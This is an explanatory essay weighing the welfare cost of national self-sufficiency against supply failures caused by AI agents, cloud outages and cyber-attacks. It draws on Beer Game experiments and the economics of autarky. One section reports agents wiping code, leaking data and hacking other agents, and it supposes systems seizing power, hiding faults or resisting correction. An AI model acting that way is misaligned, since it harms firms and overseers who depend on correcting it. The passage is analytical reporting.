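# The cost of local self-sufficiency as insurance against AI-driven supply failure

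## What would self-sufficiency insure against, and what counts as its price?

Self-sufficiency is the share of its own needs that a household, an area or a country can meet from its own production. The extreme case is autarky, where a place doesn't trade and so consumes only what it produces. Hardly anyone lives that way, because buying from people who can make a thing more cheaply usually makes both sides richer. But the buyer then depends on the seller and on the systems that handle the orders, payments and deliveries. Companies are handing more of that work to artificial intelligence (AI), from forecasting demand to routing trucks. If such systems failed in many places at once, a country that made more of its own food, medicines and spare parts might lose less than its neighbours. In years without a failure, it would be poorer than it had to be. That yearly loss works like an insurance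 premium, and the question is whether the protection is worth it.

### How a loaf of bread reaches a shop

A supply chain is the series of firms and steps that turns raw materials into something on a shelf. The UK government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* gives details of the ingredients in British sliced white bread. Millers blend British wheat with imported wheat, and Canada and Germany together supplied roughly 40 to 60 percent of the imports between 2021 and 2023. The farmers who grow the British wheat need nitrogen. About half of the country's supply comes from manure, and the other half comes from abroad as fertiliser or the raw material for it. The law requires millers to add calcium carbonate, iron, niacin and thiamin (the last two are B vitamins) to all flour except wholemeal. The calcium carbonate all comes from one quarry site in France, and the niacin and thiamin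 all come from China because they are hard to synthesise and earn little profit.

Little of this is kept in storage. Some of the larger mills take a tanker of calcium carbonate once or twice a week and hold no large reserve, which is known as just-in-time supply. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found the same practice across food retailing in *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026). Holding stock is expensive, so lean supply keeps prices down, but it leaves shops and mills exposed when a delivery fails. The chain also depends on digital systems. In 2025, cyber-attacks on the core systems of the retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op disrupted their daily operations without physically damaging any farms or bakeries.

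The World Bank's *World Development Report 2020* defines a global value chain as one with at least two steps in different countries. Trade through such chains came to about 17 percent of world GDP in 2024, adjusted for inflation, compared with about 31 percent for all trade, according to *Trends in Global Value Chains*, published in July 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. One way to read the 17 percent is that a dollar of world output needs about 17 cents of imported inputs. The share was about 16 percent in 2008, so OECD figures show no general retreat from foreign supply, despite talk of one since the pandemic. The share varies widely by industry. It is above 35 percent of gross output in refined fuels, chemicals, electronics, basic metals, motor vehicles, and air and sea transport, and much of the rest of the economy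 buys from those industries.

None of this means that a world without value chains would be 17 percent poorer. The figure adds up what imported inputs cost, and an input can cost far less than its absence would. Thiamin is a tiny part of the price of a loaf, yet a mill without it cannot legally sell white flour. Sunflower oil went the other way. When Russia's invasion cut off Ukrainian supplies in 2022, many British food manufacturers rewrote their recipes for other oils and carried on. (Thiamin may be less of a trap than it looks, since a government could suspend the fortification rule in an emergency. It could not suspend a wheat plant's need for nitrogen.)

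### Which failures count

An AI-driven systemic failure is a loss of supply across many sectors at once that starts in AI systems or spreads through them. It can start there because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and a fault in one model can reach everything built on it. A failure can also spread through AI systems that are all working as designed, since systemic risks can come from the way many systems interact with each other and with markets, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A flood or a port closure could come first, and automated reactions to it could then cause most of the damage.

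Britain's recent shortages have been of a more ordinary kind. The National Audit Office reviewed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the cyber-attacks on retailers, and found that overall food availability held up through all of them, mostly without government help. Food prices rose 19.2 percent in the year to March 2023. Supply held up in large part because firms could quickly switch suppliers or find substitutes anywhere in the world, so trade served as the insurance. Self-sufficiency has a distinct advantage only when firms can't switch, because the other suppliers have failed too or because nobody can place an order, pay for it or move the goods. British officials think a national power cut could disrupt food supply in this way. Neither the government nor the industry has ever faced such an event, so evidence from past shortages applies only in part.

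Local production cannot insure against human extinction, because anything capable of killing everyone would have to reach self-sufficient communities too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent outcomes, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover and a lasting loss of human control over the future, and distinguishes all three from severe but recoverable disasters. Farms and workshops that run without distant suppliers might help keep a disaster recoverable. That is a reasonable argument for having some, but nobody can measure this benefit in the same terms as the price of flour, so the cost comparison has to leave it out. The comparison covers only the recoverable cases, which involve weeks, months or perhaps a few years of badly reduced supply.

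### The comparison in words

Whether a protective measure is worth having depends on four quantities. The first is the premium, the income given up every year to have the measure in place, whether or not a failure occurs. Then come the chance of a failure in any one year, the loss if it happens, and the share of that loss the measure would prevent. On average the measure pays when

*the premium is smaller than the chance of failure × the loss × the share of the loss prevented.*

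A measure that costs 1 percent of income a year and saves 10 percent of a year's income in each failure is worthwhile only if failures happen more than once a decade. Losses that last several years must be converted to the same unit, so three years at 10 percent below normal count as about 30 percent of one year's income.

People often forget the last quantity. A farm that replaces foreign wheat but still needs foreign fertiliser, and takes its orders through the same cloud service as everyone else, may prevent very little of the loss when that service goes down. Insurers use the term basis risk for the chance that a policy does not pay out in the event that causes the loss. For self-sufficiency this risk may be large, because local production can still depend on foreign inputs and shared services.

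The analogy with household insurance does not hold when AI systems share a model, because they can all fail together. An insurer can cover house fires cheaply because they are mostly independent, so the many owners whose houses stand pay for the few whose houses burn. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system, model a growing fleet of AI agents built on one common model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Adding agents spreads out the risks peculiar to each agent but not the risk they share, so the average loss in the worst cases never falls below a certain floor, however large the fleet. The paper is about finance, but the same reasoning applies to bakeries. If every bakery stops on the same day, no fund of bakery premiums can buy bread. The protection has to exist beforehand as flour, machines or people who know what to do. Its premium is the real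 output given up to provide it, whereas an ordinary premium is mostly money passed from one policyholder to another.

The product above is also too strict, because most people would pay somewhat more than their average loss to escape a small chance of ruin, which is why they buy fire insurance. If the loss is catastrophic, a premium slightly above the average saving can still be sensible, but one many times larger is harder to defend.

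Governments already make this comparison, but seldom with numbers. After a 2023 exercise exposed weaknesses, Britain's food ministry considered writing a full emergency plan for food, but judged the cost disproportionate to the level and likelihood of the risk. The National Audit Office found that the ministry had decided this without explicitly assessing how much risk it was willing to accept. The judgement may well have been right, but it is difficult for anyone else to check without written figures.

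### Why GDP is the wrong unit

Premium and loss need a common scale. Welfare cost, the share of income people would give up to avoid a change, is a better one than the usual choice, gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. If the people of a country would be as content to lose 5 percent of their income as to lose foreign trade, then the welfare cost of autarky for them is 5 percent.

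The two measures differ because GDP counts production whether or not it makes anybody better off. Suppose a government builds a vitamin plant and pays its staff to wait for an emergency. Their wages add to GDP, but households pay the taxes and consume no more than before, so for them the plant's whole cost is an insurance premium. Tariffs can also make the measures differ. If a large country taxes imports, foreign sellers may cut their prices, and its consumers then lose less than the fall in its GDP indicates, at least until other countries retaliate.

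GDP misses more of the harm in a crisis than in normal times. A family that goes a week without food loses far more than a week's grocery bill, but GDP counts only the lost sales. Most published estimates still use GDP. The OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*, for instance, estimates that a worldwide turn towards home production would cost more than 5 percent of world GDP. Comparing that figure with hunger or a hospital shutdown mixes different kinds of loss, and probably makes protection look like worse value than it is.

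### Self-sufficient at what scale, and compared with what?

A household can store food and grow vegetables. A town can run a bakery, and a farming region might feed itself, if not well, but neither is likely to make its own vitamins or tractor parts. A country can produce much more, and a bloc of allies that trade freely can produce nearly everything. Each larger group keeps more of the gains from specialisation, which lowers the premium, but it also relies on more shared systems. If allies pooled their farms and factories but ran them all on the same two or three AI models, they would spread other risks but still be exposed together to an AI failure.

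Self-sufficiency statistics need careful reading at any scale. Britain's food ratio, about 60 percent in 2025, is the farm-gate value of all the raw food the country produces divided by the value of the raw food it consumes. Food grown for export raises the ratio. Reliance on imported fertiliser and animal feed does not lower it, so the ratio would be unchanged on the day fertiliser imports stopped. A ratio of 60 percent therefore does not mean that Britain could feed three people in five by itself.

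Home supply has bad years too. *The impact of poor harvests on the supply of milling wheat* (2025), by the British energy and climate think tank ECIU, puts the wheat lost to poor harvests between 2020 and 2024 at the equivalent of 4.4 billion loaves, more than a year's bread for the country. Britain could import wheat to fill the gap, but a fully self-sufficient Britain would have had to eat less bread. OECD modelling finds a similar pattern in economies generally, where a shock in another industry at home tends to hurt an industry more than a shock abroad does, because most industries still buy and sell mainly at home.

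Relocalisation is policy that moves part of production, or of the sourcing of inputs, from abroad to home. Governments do it with import tariffs, subsidies and limits on foreign sourcing, and they usually aim well short of autarky. Four alternatives compete with it for the same money:

- Several suppliers. A firm buys from more than one source, so that one failure does not stop it. This is often cheap and works well in ordinary shortages, but it fails if all the suppliers depend on the same system. Sometimes it is not even available: British carbon dioxide suppliers often own the delivery equipment, which makes it hard for a food company to change over in a hurry.
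- Stockpiles. These work whatever the cause of the failure, until they run out. Bread itself keeps badly, so the stock would have to be grain, flour or vitamins, and somebody would still have to bake.
- Standby capacity, meaning plant, staff or contracts kept ready for an emergency and otherwise idle or underused. An English quarry at Steeple Morden used to supply the calcium carbonate for British flour and could have served this purpose. It has stopped making the food-grade product.
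- Fallback operation, which is running a mill, warehouse, farm or utility by hand or with simple local software when its AI or cloud service is down. It does not replace any missing ingredient. It does deal directly with the failure in question, and the others mostly do not.

A sensible country would combine these. A few months of stored vitamins plus a mill that can run by hand might save as many loaves as a domestic vitamin industry, for much less money. The evidence on whether this holds generally is fragmented. Economists have estimated the costs of lost trade, pandemics and cyber events in separate studies, with different units and different assumptions about what keeps working. The OECD trade models leave out the payment system, which an AI failure might well disable first. Pandemic data come from a period when workers fell ill and shoppers changed their habits but computers kept running.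 Studies of AI risk describe how failure could happen but rarely estimate its cost or probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

The comparison therefore has to combine estimates that were not designed to be used together. Adding them without adjusting for the overlap would count some losses twice, because the measured cost of a pandemic already includes some of the cost of interrupted trade.

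## How could AI-run supply chains fail in many places at once?

To stock yoghurt, a supermarket has to forecast how many pots it will sell, order them, find a truck and a route, and tell a warehouse which pallets to load. Software has done much of this for decades, mostly by formula. Under one common formula, the order-up-to rule, the software orders enough each day to bring stock back to a fixed target. Machine learning later improved the forecasts used in such formulas. The newest tool is the AI agent, a program built on a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots) that can read a description of a situation, choose an action and carry it out without asking anyone.

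Few firms seem to have let AI agents run a whole supply chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most uses so far are narrow, with one model doing one job such as forecasting demand or restocking. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature way of governing them. These figures cover agents of every kind, not just those that buy stock or route trucks, and leave out companies without AI, so the share of supply decisions that agents make is probably much lower.

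Dependence on shared computing is easier to measure. More than 60 percent of British businesses rely on cloud services (computing rented from large data centres) for critical operations, as do more than 80 percent of the hundred largest listed companies. CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns* reports these figures from the insurer Parametrix and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of major cyber events.

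Firms that share a provider can suffer a common-mode failure, in which many separate systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Travellers could not avoid the disruption by switching to another airline that ran the same software.

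AI-run supply chains could fail in many places at once in at least four ways. A model or cloud service that many firms use could go down. Agents could amplify each other's orders until the chain stops working. Attackers could use AI to disrupt logistics or power. AI systems could also act against the intentions of the people who run them. The evidence for outages and amplified orders is much better than the evidence for the other two.

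### When a shared service goes down

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email system failed in more than 70 countries. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a dormant Windows defect in the gateway servers of Exchange Online, the system behind Outlook. Three ordinary conditions had coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. The service could have carried this load without the defect, but the defect made servers stop responding. The system automatically sent their traffic to other servers, which overloaded in turn. Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that a Microsoft executive called this a cascading failure and that the company had encountered the bug before.

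In Britain, almost all hospital trusts had email outages, some medical staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans (Breese, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*). Food kept moving, and although the supermarket chain Asda could not register new online customers or reset passwords, its shops opened as normal and it reported no supply problems. In *Microsoft outage hits global food and drink* (Robinson, 2026), a senior source at a large fresh-food supplier guessed that this was because many food companies take orders through their own systems, so an email failure stops them discussing an order but not filling it. The head of the trade body Logistics UK added that many food and drink businesses train for such events and keep manual processes ready.

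So the outage disrupted the food industry's email but left its ordering systems mostly unaffected, and staff could switch to telephones, WhatsApp or Slack. A failure in a cloud region that runs both the ordering system and its substitutes would be harder to work around.

Microsoft blames the outage on a Windows defect, so this wasn't an AI failure either, although the company's AI assistant, Copilot, went down along with the email. *Microsoft Outage* (Haranas, Burke and Millward, 2026) lists the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected. Ordinary outages and AI failures need different safeguards. Better testing of AI models would not have kept Copilot running, and a second email provider would not stop an agent from ordering the wrong thing. But as firms hand over more purchasing to agents, an ordinary outage will stop more of the physical economy, particularly if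 the staff who once placed orders by telephone have left.

### When agents amplify each other's orders

A supply chain can also fail while every computer in it works. In the bullwhip effect, small swings in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. A shop that sells a little more than usual orders extra to rebuild its stock. Its wholesaler sees orders rise by more than customer demand did, adds its own safety margin, and places an even bigger order with its supplier. When the extra goods arrive, nobody needs them and orders collapse.

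Business schools teach this with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much to order from the next one up the chain, and the factory decides how much to make. They pay for holding stock and for orders they can't yet fill. They cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks. In the standard version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Human players reliably turn that one increase into wild swings at the factory.

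Long and colleagues put LLM agents in all four seats and compared them with more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech. With no special help, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had costs 33 percent lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model, had costs 77 percent lower. Better instructions, a spending limit and a central program that shared current customer demand brought the best saving to about 80 percent. Some older models had costs roughly twice the students'. Earlier experiments found that professional managers do about as well as students in this game.

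Long and colleagues played each 25-week game 30 times with the same demand and instructions, but costs still varied widely. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was 26 percent of the average cost for Qwen-3, 45 percent for GPT-5 mini and 52 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta. A firm that got good results when testing such a system could therefore get very different ones the next month.

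They call this instability the agent bullwhip, and they divide the variation in orders into two parts:

*variation in an order = variation passed on from customers + variation the agents create themselves.*

Sharing sales data reduces only the variation in orders that comes from customers. To isolate the variation that comes from the agents, the researchers held customer demand at exactly 4 units every week. Orders still differed from game to game, slightly at the retailer and much more at the factory. The differences also grew over the weeks, because one unusual order changes the stock levels that affect every later decision.

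Asking the model the same question 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, because most of the answers contained the same mistakes. The model over-reacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods already on the way. A thousand firms that all consulted one model would have a similar problem, since their answers would not be independent.

Training worked much better. The researchers simulated groups of games, compared the costs that followed each order with the costs at the same point in the other games, and adjusted the model to make orders that led to lower costs more likely. They trained one model on all four positions, then had a separate copy play each position with only local information. Qwen-3's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the spread in its costs fell from 26 to 13 percent, and the cost of its worst game fell from 2,847 to 1,353.

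A spending limit needed no training. Capping total spending at twice total customer demand cut Qwen-3's average cost by about 22 percent and its worst cost by 45 percent, and reduced its spread to 12 percent. An earlier budget cap in the same paper saved that model only 3 percent, so the gain seems to depend heavily on the details of the cap. But a firm facing a real shortage in a crisis may need to order far more than usual, which a tight cap would prevent.

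When each company's model was trained only on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is the more realistic case, because real supply chains consist of separate firms that seldom show each other their costs. The successful version needs one model for the whole chain, which would make ordering steadier but also give every company the same possible point of failure.

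Evidence from newer models is inconclusive. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, ran a similar four-company chain with three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. In half the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three of the twelve rounds. Amar's bullwhip ratio is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio above 1 means that orders vary more than demand. The ratio averaged between 7 and 25 at the retailer and between 13 and 179 at the supplier, depending on the model and on whether there was a fire. A textbook order-up-to rule also amplified demand swings, with ratios of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier without a fire, and 7 and 120 with one. Still, every chain of agents met at least 94 percent of customer demand in every game.

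The experiment is decent evidence that these agents amplify demand, but very poor evidence of how much. It used only three sequences of customer demand for each condition. When Amar replayed GPT-6 Luna's games with the same demand and settings, the supplier's ratio in one game went from 8 to 134. In one set of games, the fire appeared to multiply the factory's swings by about six, while in the other it appeared to have almost no effect.

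A fault in the set-up may be more instructive than the ratios. Some calls to the models failed (22 of 288 for DeepSeek in the first round), and the game recorded each failed call as an order for zero units. If a real firm's software did the same when its agent lost its connection, the firm's suppliers would see its orders drop to zero. An outage at an AI provider would then affect companies that had never used that provider.

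Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested larger models in a simulated supply chain where an overseas factory ships to an importer through a port. On day 11, all four companies in the chain receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent, and on day 17 the port either closes for three days or stays open. In the best simple response they found, the importer adds half the expected shortage to its stock, the other companies change nothing, and the chain saves a little money. If all four companies stock up, the chain loses money because the retailer and wholesaler drain the importer's stock just before the port may close.

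Three of the four models over-reacted when the update showed the storm heading for the port. Compared with a rule that covers the full expected shortage, GPT-6.2 Sol's chain ordered 1.8 times as much extra, Claude Sonnet 5.5's 2.4 times and Claude Opus 5.5's 3.3 times. GPT-6.1 Terra's chain ordered about as much extra as the rule. Average costs were higher with the warnings in every chain, by roughly 7 percent for Opus and 16 percent for Sonnet, but the smaller increases for the two OpenAI models could be due to chance. Even when the port closed, the warning did not lower average costs in any chain.

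AI could plausibly turn news into a shortage this way. If many firms use the same few models and receive the same alarm on the same morning, they may all place large orders within hours. People also rush to order, but seldom so nearly at once. In calm conditions, however, orders in all four of these chains varied less than customer demand did, the opposite of Amar's result. The models were larger than Amar's, and they knew the pattern of demand in advance. AI purchasing therefore does not always amplify swings in demand, and the amplification may shrink as models improve.

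All three experiments follow one product along a single line of companies, with the same model making decisions for each company. Real firms have other suppliers and can phone each other, which may make failures less severe. But the experiments also leave out competition among many separate chains for the same ships or raw materials, which could make a simultaneous rush much worse.

### Attackers, and agents that act on their own

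In late August 2025 a cyber-attack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its IT systems and halt production worldwide. Its British factories, which typically make around 1,000 cars a day, stood idle for over a month, and the disruption reached more than 5,000 organisations (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Suppliers suffered badly although the attackers' target was their customer, which shows that a single large buyer can also be a shared weakness.

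Jackson lists AI help for conventional hacking among the risks that researchers have seen or are studying. The main worry for supply chains is that if AI does more of the work, a group that could once attack one manufacturer might attack twenty, or might reach something they all share, such as a software supplier, a railway or the power grid. An attack on the grid would be the worst of these, because a warehouse without electricity can't run its AI or most of the substitutes for it.

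AI systems could also cause the damage without an attacker. In the incidents Jackson collects, agents wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and hacked other agents inside the same firm. Most such incidents look like blunders. Jackson separately discusses deliberate harm, such as a system disrupting infrastructure to secure more power for itself.

There is little evidence on deliberate disobedience by AI agents in supply chains. In the main results of Amar's experiment, the game blocked 9 of 864 orders for breaking its rules, nearly all because a company couldn't pay, and a keyword search of the agents' messages found no proposal for a secret payment. But the agents knew that the game recorded violations, and they had no way to move money between companies. Disobedience is dangerous mainly because the resulting failure could last a long time. Engineers can usually end an outage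 once they find the fault, but a system working against its operators might hide the fault or resist correction, and the loss would continue for as long as it succeeded.

### What past failures have cost

Published loss estimates are hard to compare because they count different things. For the November outage, *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) gives two estimates of the revenue Microsoft itself will lose. Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* reports an estimate of insurance claims by the risk modeller CyberCube. *Apagão do Microsoft 365* (Martins, 2026), written for a civic group, roughly estimates lost output in Portugal.

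The Cyber Monitoring Centre produced most of the British figures. Wells (2025) gives the Centre's range for Jaguar Land Rover, and IT Pro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare* covers the attacks on Marks and Spencer and Co-op. *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* (Muncaster, 2026) covers an IT failure at Britain's air traffic control service.

Several of the figures are estimates for events that have not happened. Parametrix and the Centre modelled a day without one of two Amazon cloud regions. The accountancy firm KPMG modelled a cyber-attack on the railways, and the results are in techUK's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*. In 2018 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, commissioned a scenario in which a leading cloud company fails. Verisk's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost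 US economy* gives the result.

| Event | Estimated loss | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft outage, November 2026 | Over $200m (Microsoft executive); nearly $500m (CNBC) | Microsoft's own lost revenue | Ehsan |
| Same outage | Probably under $100m; upper bound $350m | Insurance claims worldwide | Actuarial Post |
| Same outage, Portugal | €25m to €180m; central case about €75m | Lost output over 20 hours | Martins |
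| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | £1.6bn to £2.1bn; central estimate £1.9bn | Damage across the UK | Wells |
| Marks and Spencer and Co-op attacks, 2025 | £270m to £440m | Cost of both attacks | IT Pro |
| UK air traffic control failure | £33m | Cost to the UK economy | Muncaster |
| Scenario: 24 hours without Amazon's Dublin region | £1bn | Revenue of UK firms that use it directly | Parametrix |
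| Scenario: 24 hours without Amazon's Virginia region | £650m | Revenue of UK firms that use it directly | Parametrix |
| Scenario: cyber-attack on UK rail | £1.8bn | One week of disruption | techUK |
| Scenario: top cloud provider down three days or more | $15bn | Losses to US businesses | Verisk |

The real losses are small compared with a national economy. The Jaguar Land Rover attack was the costliest cyber event in British history when the estimate appeared, yet the loss was less than a tenth of one percent of a year's GDP. The low insurance estimate for the Microsoft outage should be read with caution because it excludes harm to patients whose operations were cancelled. Severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38, well past the 8 to 12 hours that such policies commonly make a customer wait before coverage begins. CyberCube still expects few claims, because only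 some policies cover an accidental failure at an outside provider and most businesses can make sales without email.

The cloud scenarios probably underestimate the losses. They leave out customers of the firms that go down, and in the Jaguar Land Rover case many of the victims were other companies. Multiplying a one-day figure by 30 also doesn't give a reliable one-month figure. A factory with three days of parts loses little output on the first day and nearly all of it on the fourth, and after a few weeks its staff may have found another way to work.

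Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) gives a much larger headline figure of $600 billion, based on a survey of 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies. The firm produced it with Splunk, which sells software for detecting and fixing the causes of downtime. The survey concerns cyber incidents across many companies, so its total doesn't show what one simultaneous failure would cost.

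These figures measure the effects of computer failures that firms couldn't fully work around, and none of them isolates losses caused by an AI system. They are useful for judging how severe such failures can be, but not how often AI will cause them.

### Will accidents become routine, or will AI repair them faster?

Jackson expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of life, an argument borrowed from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable, even with better safety devices, when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled. Tight coupling leaves little spare time or capacity to notice an error and stop it. A just-in-time supply chain already fits this description fairly well, and AI agents would add behaviour that is hard to predict, at a speed no human supervisor can match.

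Jackson then describes four possible futures but gives none of them a probability. They range from occasional small accidents, where AI's benefits easily outweigh the damage, to a "firestorm" in which the damage far exceeds the benefits. Jackson also concedes that the damage from incidents so far has been fairly modest and has fallen largely on the people and organisations that caused them. The argument is that accidents will be frequent, which doesn't establish that they will strike many firms on the same day. Frequent small accidents could even help, because firms could learn from them to keep a manual fallback.

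Others argue that AI makes supply chains more resilient. An agent can monitor every shipment around the clock, notice a closed port and find another route before a human planner could respond. Long and colleagues argue that agents could take over routine ordering and free managers to deal with major disruptions. Their results give this some support. Customer demand doubles in the Beer Game, which is a small shock, and the best agents handled it at about a fifth of the students' cost.

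The typhoon results are less encouraging. When the port closed without an early warning, the closure added 14 to 47 units to the agents' costs, compared with 55 for the order-up-to rule. But the two chains with the smallest increases, run by Opus and Sonnet, were protected by the much larger stocks they already held, and a firm can hold extra stock without AI. In normal weather, those two chains cost 44 and 77 percent more than the rule. Even so, Joo and colleagues found that all four chains cost less in normal weather than a rule that imitates human ordering, so a company that replaces people with agents might still save money.

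Automated repair often works by moving the load to a healthy neighbour. This helps when the fault is confined to one supplier, for example if its factory burns down and an agent finds another supplier within minutes. But if the neighbour has the same defect, the extra load makes it fail too, as happened with Microsoft's servers. AI could therefore make ordinary shortages rarer and shorter while leaving the rare large failure as likely as before. It could also make that failure worse if firms use their better forecasts to hold less stock. A firm that cuts its stock from five days to two saves money every normal week but has three fewer days to find a fault.

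### How likely is a failure larger than any yet seen?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the losses from a failure in many places at once, and the nearest estimates are for single companies. In the UK government's *The value of resilience*, KPMG models losses from ransomware, software that locks a firm's data until the firm pays. It estimates a 1-in-100 loss at more than £230 million for a mid-sized financial firm and close to £466 million for a large one. In many years a firm loses nothing, and a few severe cases make up most of the total.

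The odds of a general failure can't be worked out from the odds for single firms. Suppose that each of a hundred firms has a 1 percent chance of disaster every year. If their risks are independent, about one firm fails in a typical year, and all hundred practically never fail together. If their only risk is a system they all share, they all fail in the same year, once a century on average. Each firm has the same failure rate in both cases, so its own record doesn't show whether the risk is shared.

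History doesn't narrow the range much either. Suppose large firms have depended on shared cloud services for roughly ten years, without a digital failure that cut supplies across many sectors for weeks. Even if the yearly chance of such a failure were 26 percent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in ten years. The record is therefore weak evidence against any yearly chance below about one in four, though it doesn't suggest the chance is anywhere near that high. AI agents have been widely used for perhaps two years, so the same calculation rules out almost nothing for them.

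The calculation also assumes that one year is like the next, which is doubtful. The number of highly significant cyber incidents reported in Britain rose by 50 percent in 2024–25, and firms are giving AI agents more to do. Waiting for more data would be slow and possibly expensive. A government could find out more by deliberately switching off a shared service in one region for a day and recording which deliveries stop.

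## What does a country lose if it stops trading altogether?

Complete protection from foreign supply failures would require autarky, meaning no foreign trade at all. No government is seriously planning this, but its cost is a useful starting point because economists know how to estimate it and milder policies should usually cost less.

Americans spend about 8 cents of every dollar on imports. Ending trade could cost them less or more than 8 percent of their income. Much of the money would go instead to American producers who make something similar at a somewhat higher price, so people would lose only part of the 8 cents. But they could lose much more than 8 cents if some imports have no domestic substitute.

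### The formula

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large family of trade models the loss depends on only two numbers. One is the domestic share, D, the fraction of total spending that goes to home-produced goods and services. The other is the trade elasticity, e, a measure of how readily buyers switch between home and foreign supply when relative prices change. If e is 5, a 1 percent rise in the price of foreign goods cuts spending on them by about 5 percent relative to spending on home goods. The welfare cost of autarky, as a fraction of income, is

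*loss = 1 − D^(1/e)*

The simplest model that gives this result is the Armington model, in which each country makes one good that no other country makes. People like to buy some of each. To stop trade in this model, imagine raising the price of foreign goods bit by bit while wages and prices at home stay fixed. Take D = 0.92 and e = 5, which roughly fit the United States:

1. Foreign goods become 1 percent dearer. They make up 8 percent of spending, so a household's money buys about 0.08 percent less than before.
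2. Buyers switch towards home goods. Spending on foreign goods falls 5 percent relative to spending on home goods, which raises D from 0.92 to about 0.9237, or by 0.4 percent of itself.
3. Real income has therefore fallen by one-fifth as much as D has grown, and one-fifth is 1/e. This ratio stays the same at every later step. As imports shrink, a further price rise hurts less, but it also moves D less.
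4. Trade ends when D reaches 1, so D has to be multiplied by 1/0.92. Real income is then 0.92^(1/5) of what it was, or about 0.983, and the loss is about 1.7 percent.

Let W be real income, p the price of foreign goods and M = 1 − D the import share. Then d ln W = −M d ln p and d ln D = eM d ln p, so d ln W = −(1/e) d ln D. Adding up these small changes from today's D to 1 gives the formula.

The table applies it to three domestic shares. The first is close to that of the United States, the second is the average across countries in a large trade database, weighted by the size of their economies, and the third would suit a small, very open economy.

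| Domestic share | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 5 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 8.0% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 20.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.60 | 40.0% | 22.5% | 9.7% | 5.0% |

If e were exactly 1, the United States would lose 8 percent, the same as the share of its spending that goes to imports. If e were higher, it would lose less, because home goods could replace imports well enough to make up part of the loss. If e were 0.5, it would lose about 15 percent.

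### Why two numbers can be enough

In the Armington model, only shoppers adjust. In other models, workers move between industries, efficient firms grow through exports and weak ones close. Economists spent years adding such detail, partly because they hoped to find larger gains from trade. Arkolakis and his co-authors found that many of the richer models give the same loss as the simple one if D and e are the same.

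The reason is that D already reflects all this adjustment. A country that can get much better value abroad will buy a lot there, whether because of different products, lower costs or more efficient firms. Given e, we can therefore infer how much better the value is from how much the country buys. Autarky is also unusually easy to analyse because we know what D will be afterwards, whereas we would have to predict it for a partial withdrawal from trade.

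The result holds only if labour is the only input to production, so that firms use no imported parts or materials, exports pay for imports, and profits are a constant share of sales. Most importantly, the trade elasticity, e, must be the same whether a country imports a great deal or almost nothing. Arkolakis and colleagues estimate that ending trade would have cut American income by between 0.7 and 1.4 percent in 2000, using an import share of 7 percent and elasticities from 5 to 10.

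Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, explain the same idea with breakfast cereal. To measure what a new product such as Apple Cinnamon Cheerios is worth to shoppers, economists estimate how sales fall as its price rises, up to the price at which nobody buys it. The area under this demand curve and above the current price measures what shoppers would lose if the product disappeared. Economists can treat imports as one very large product, made by foreign workers with foreign land and machines, that would disappear if the country stopped trading.

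### How much does the United States import, and how replaceable is it?

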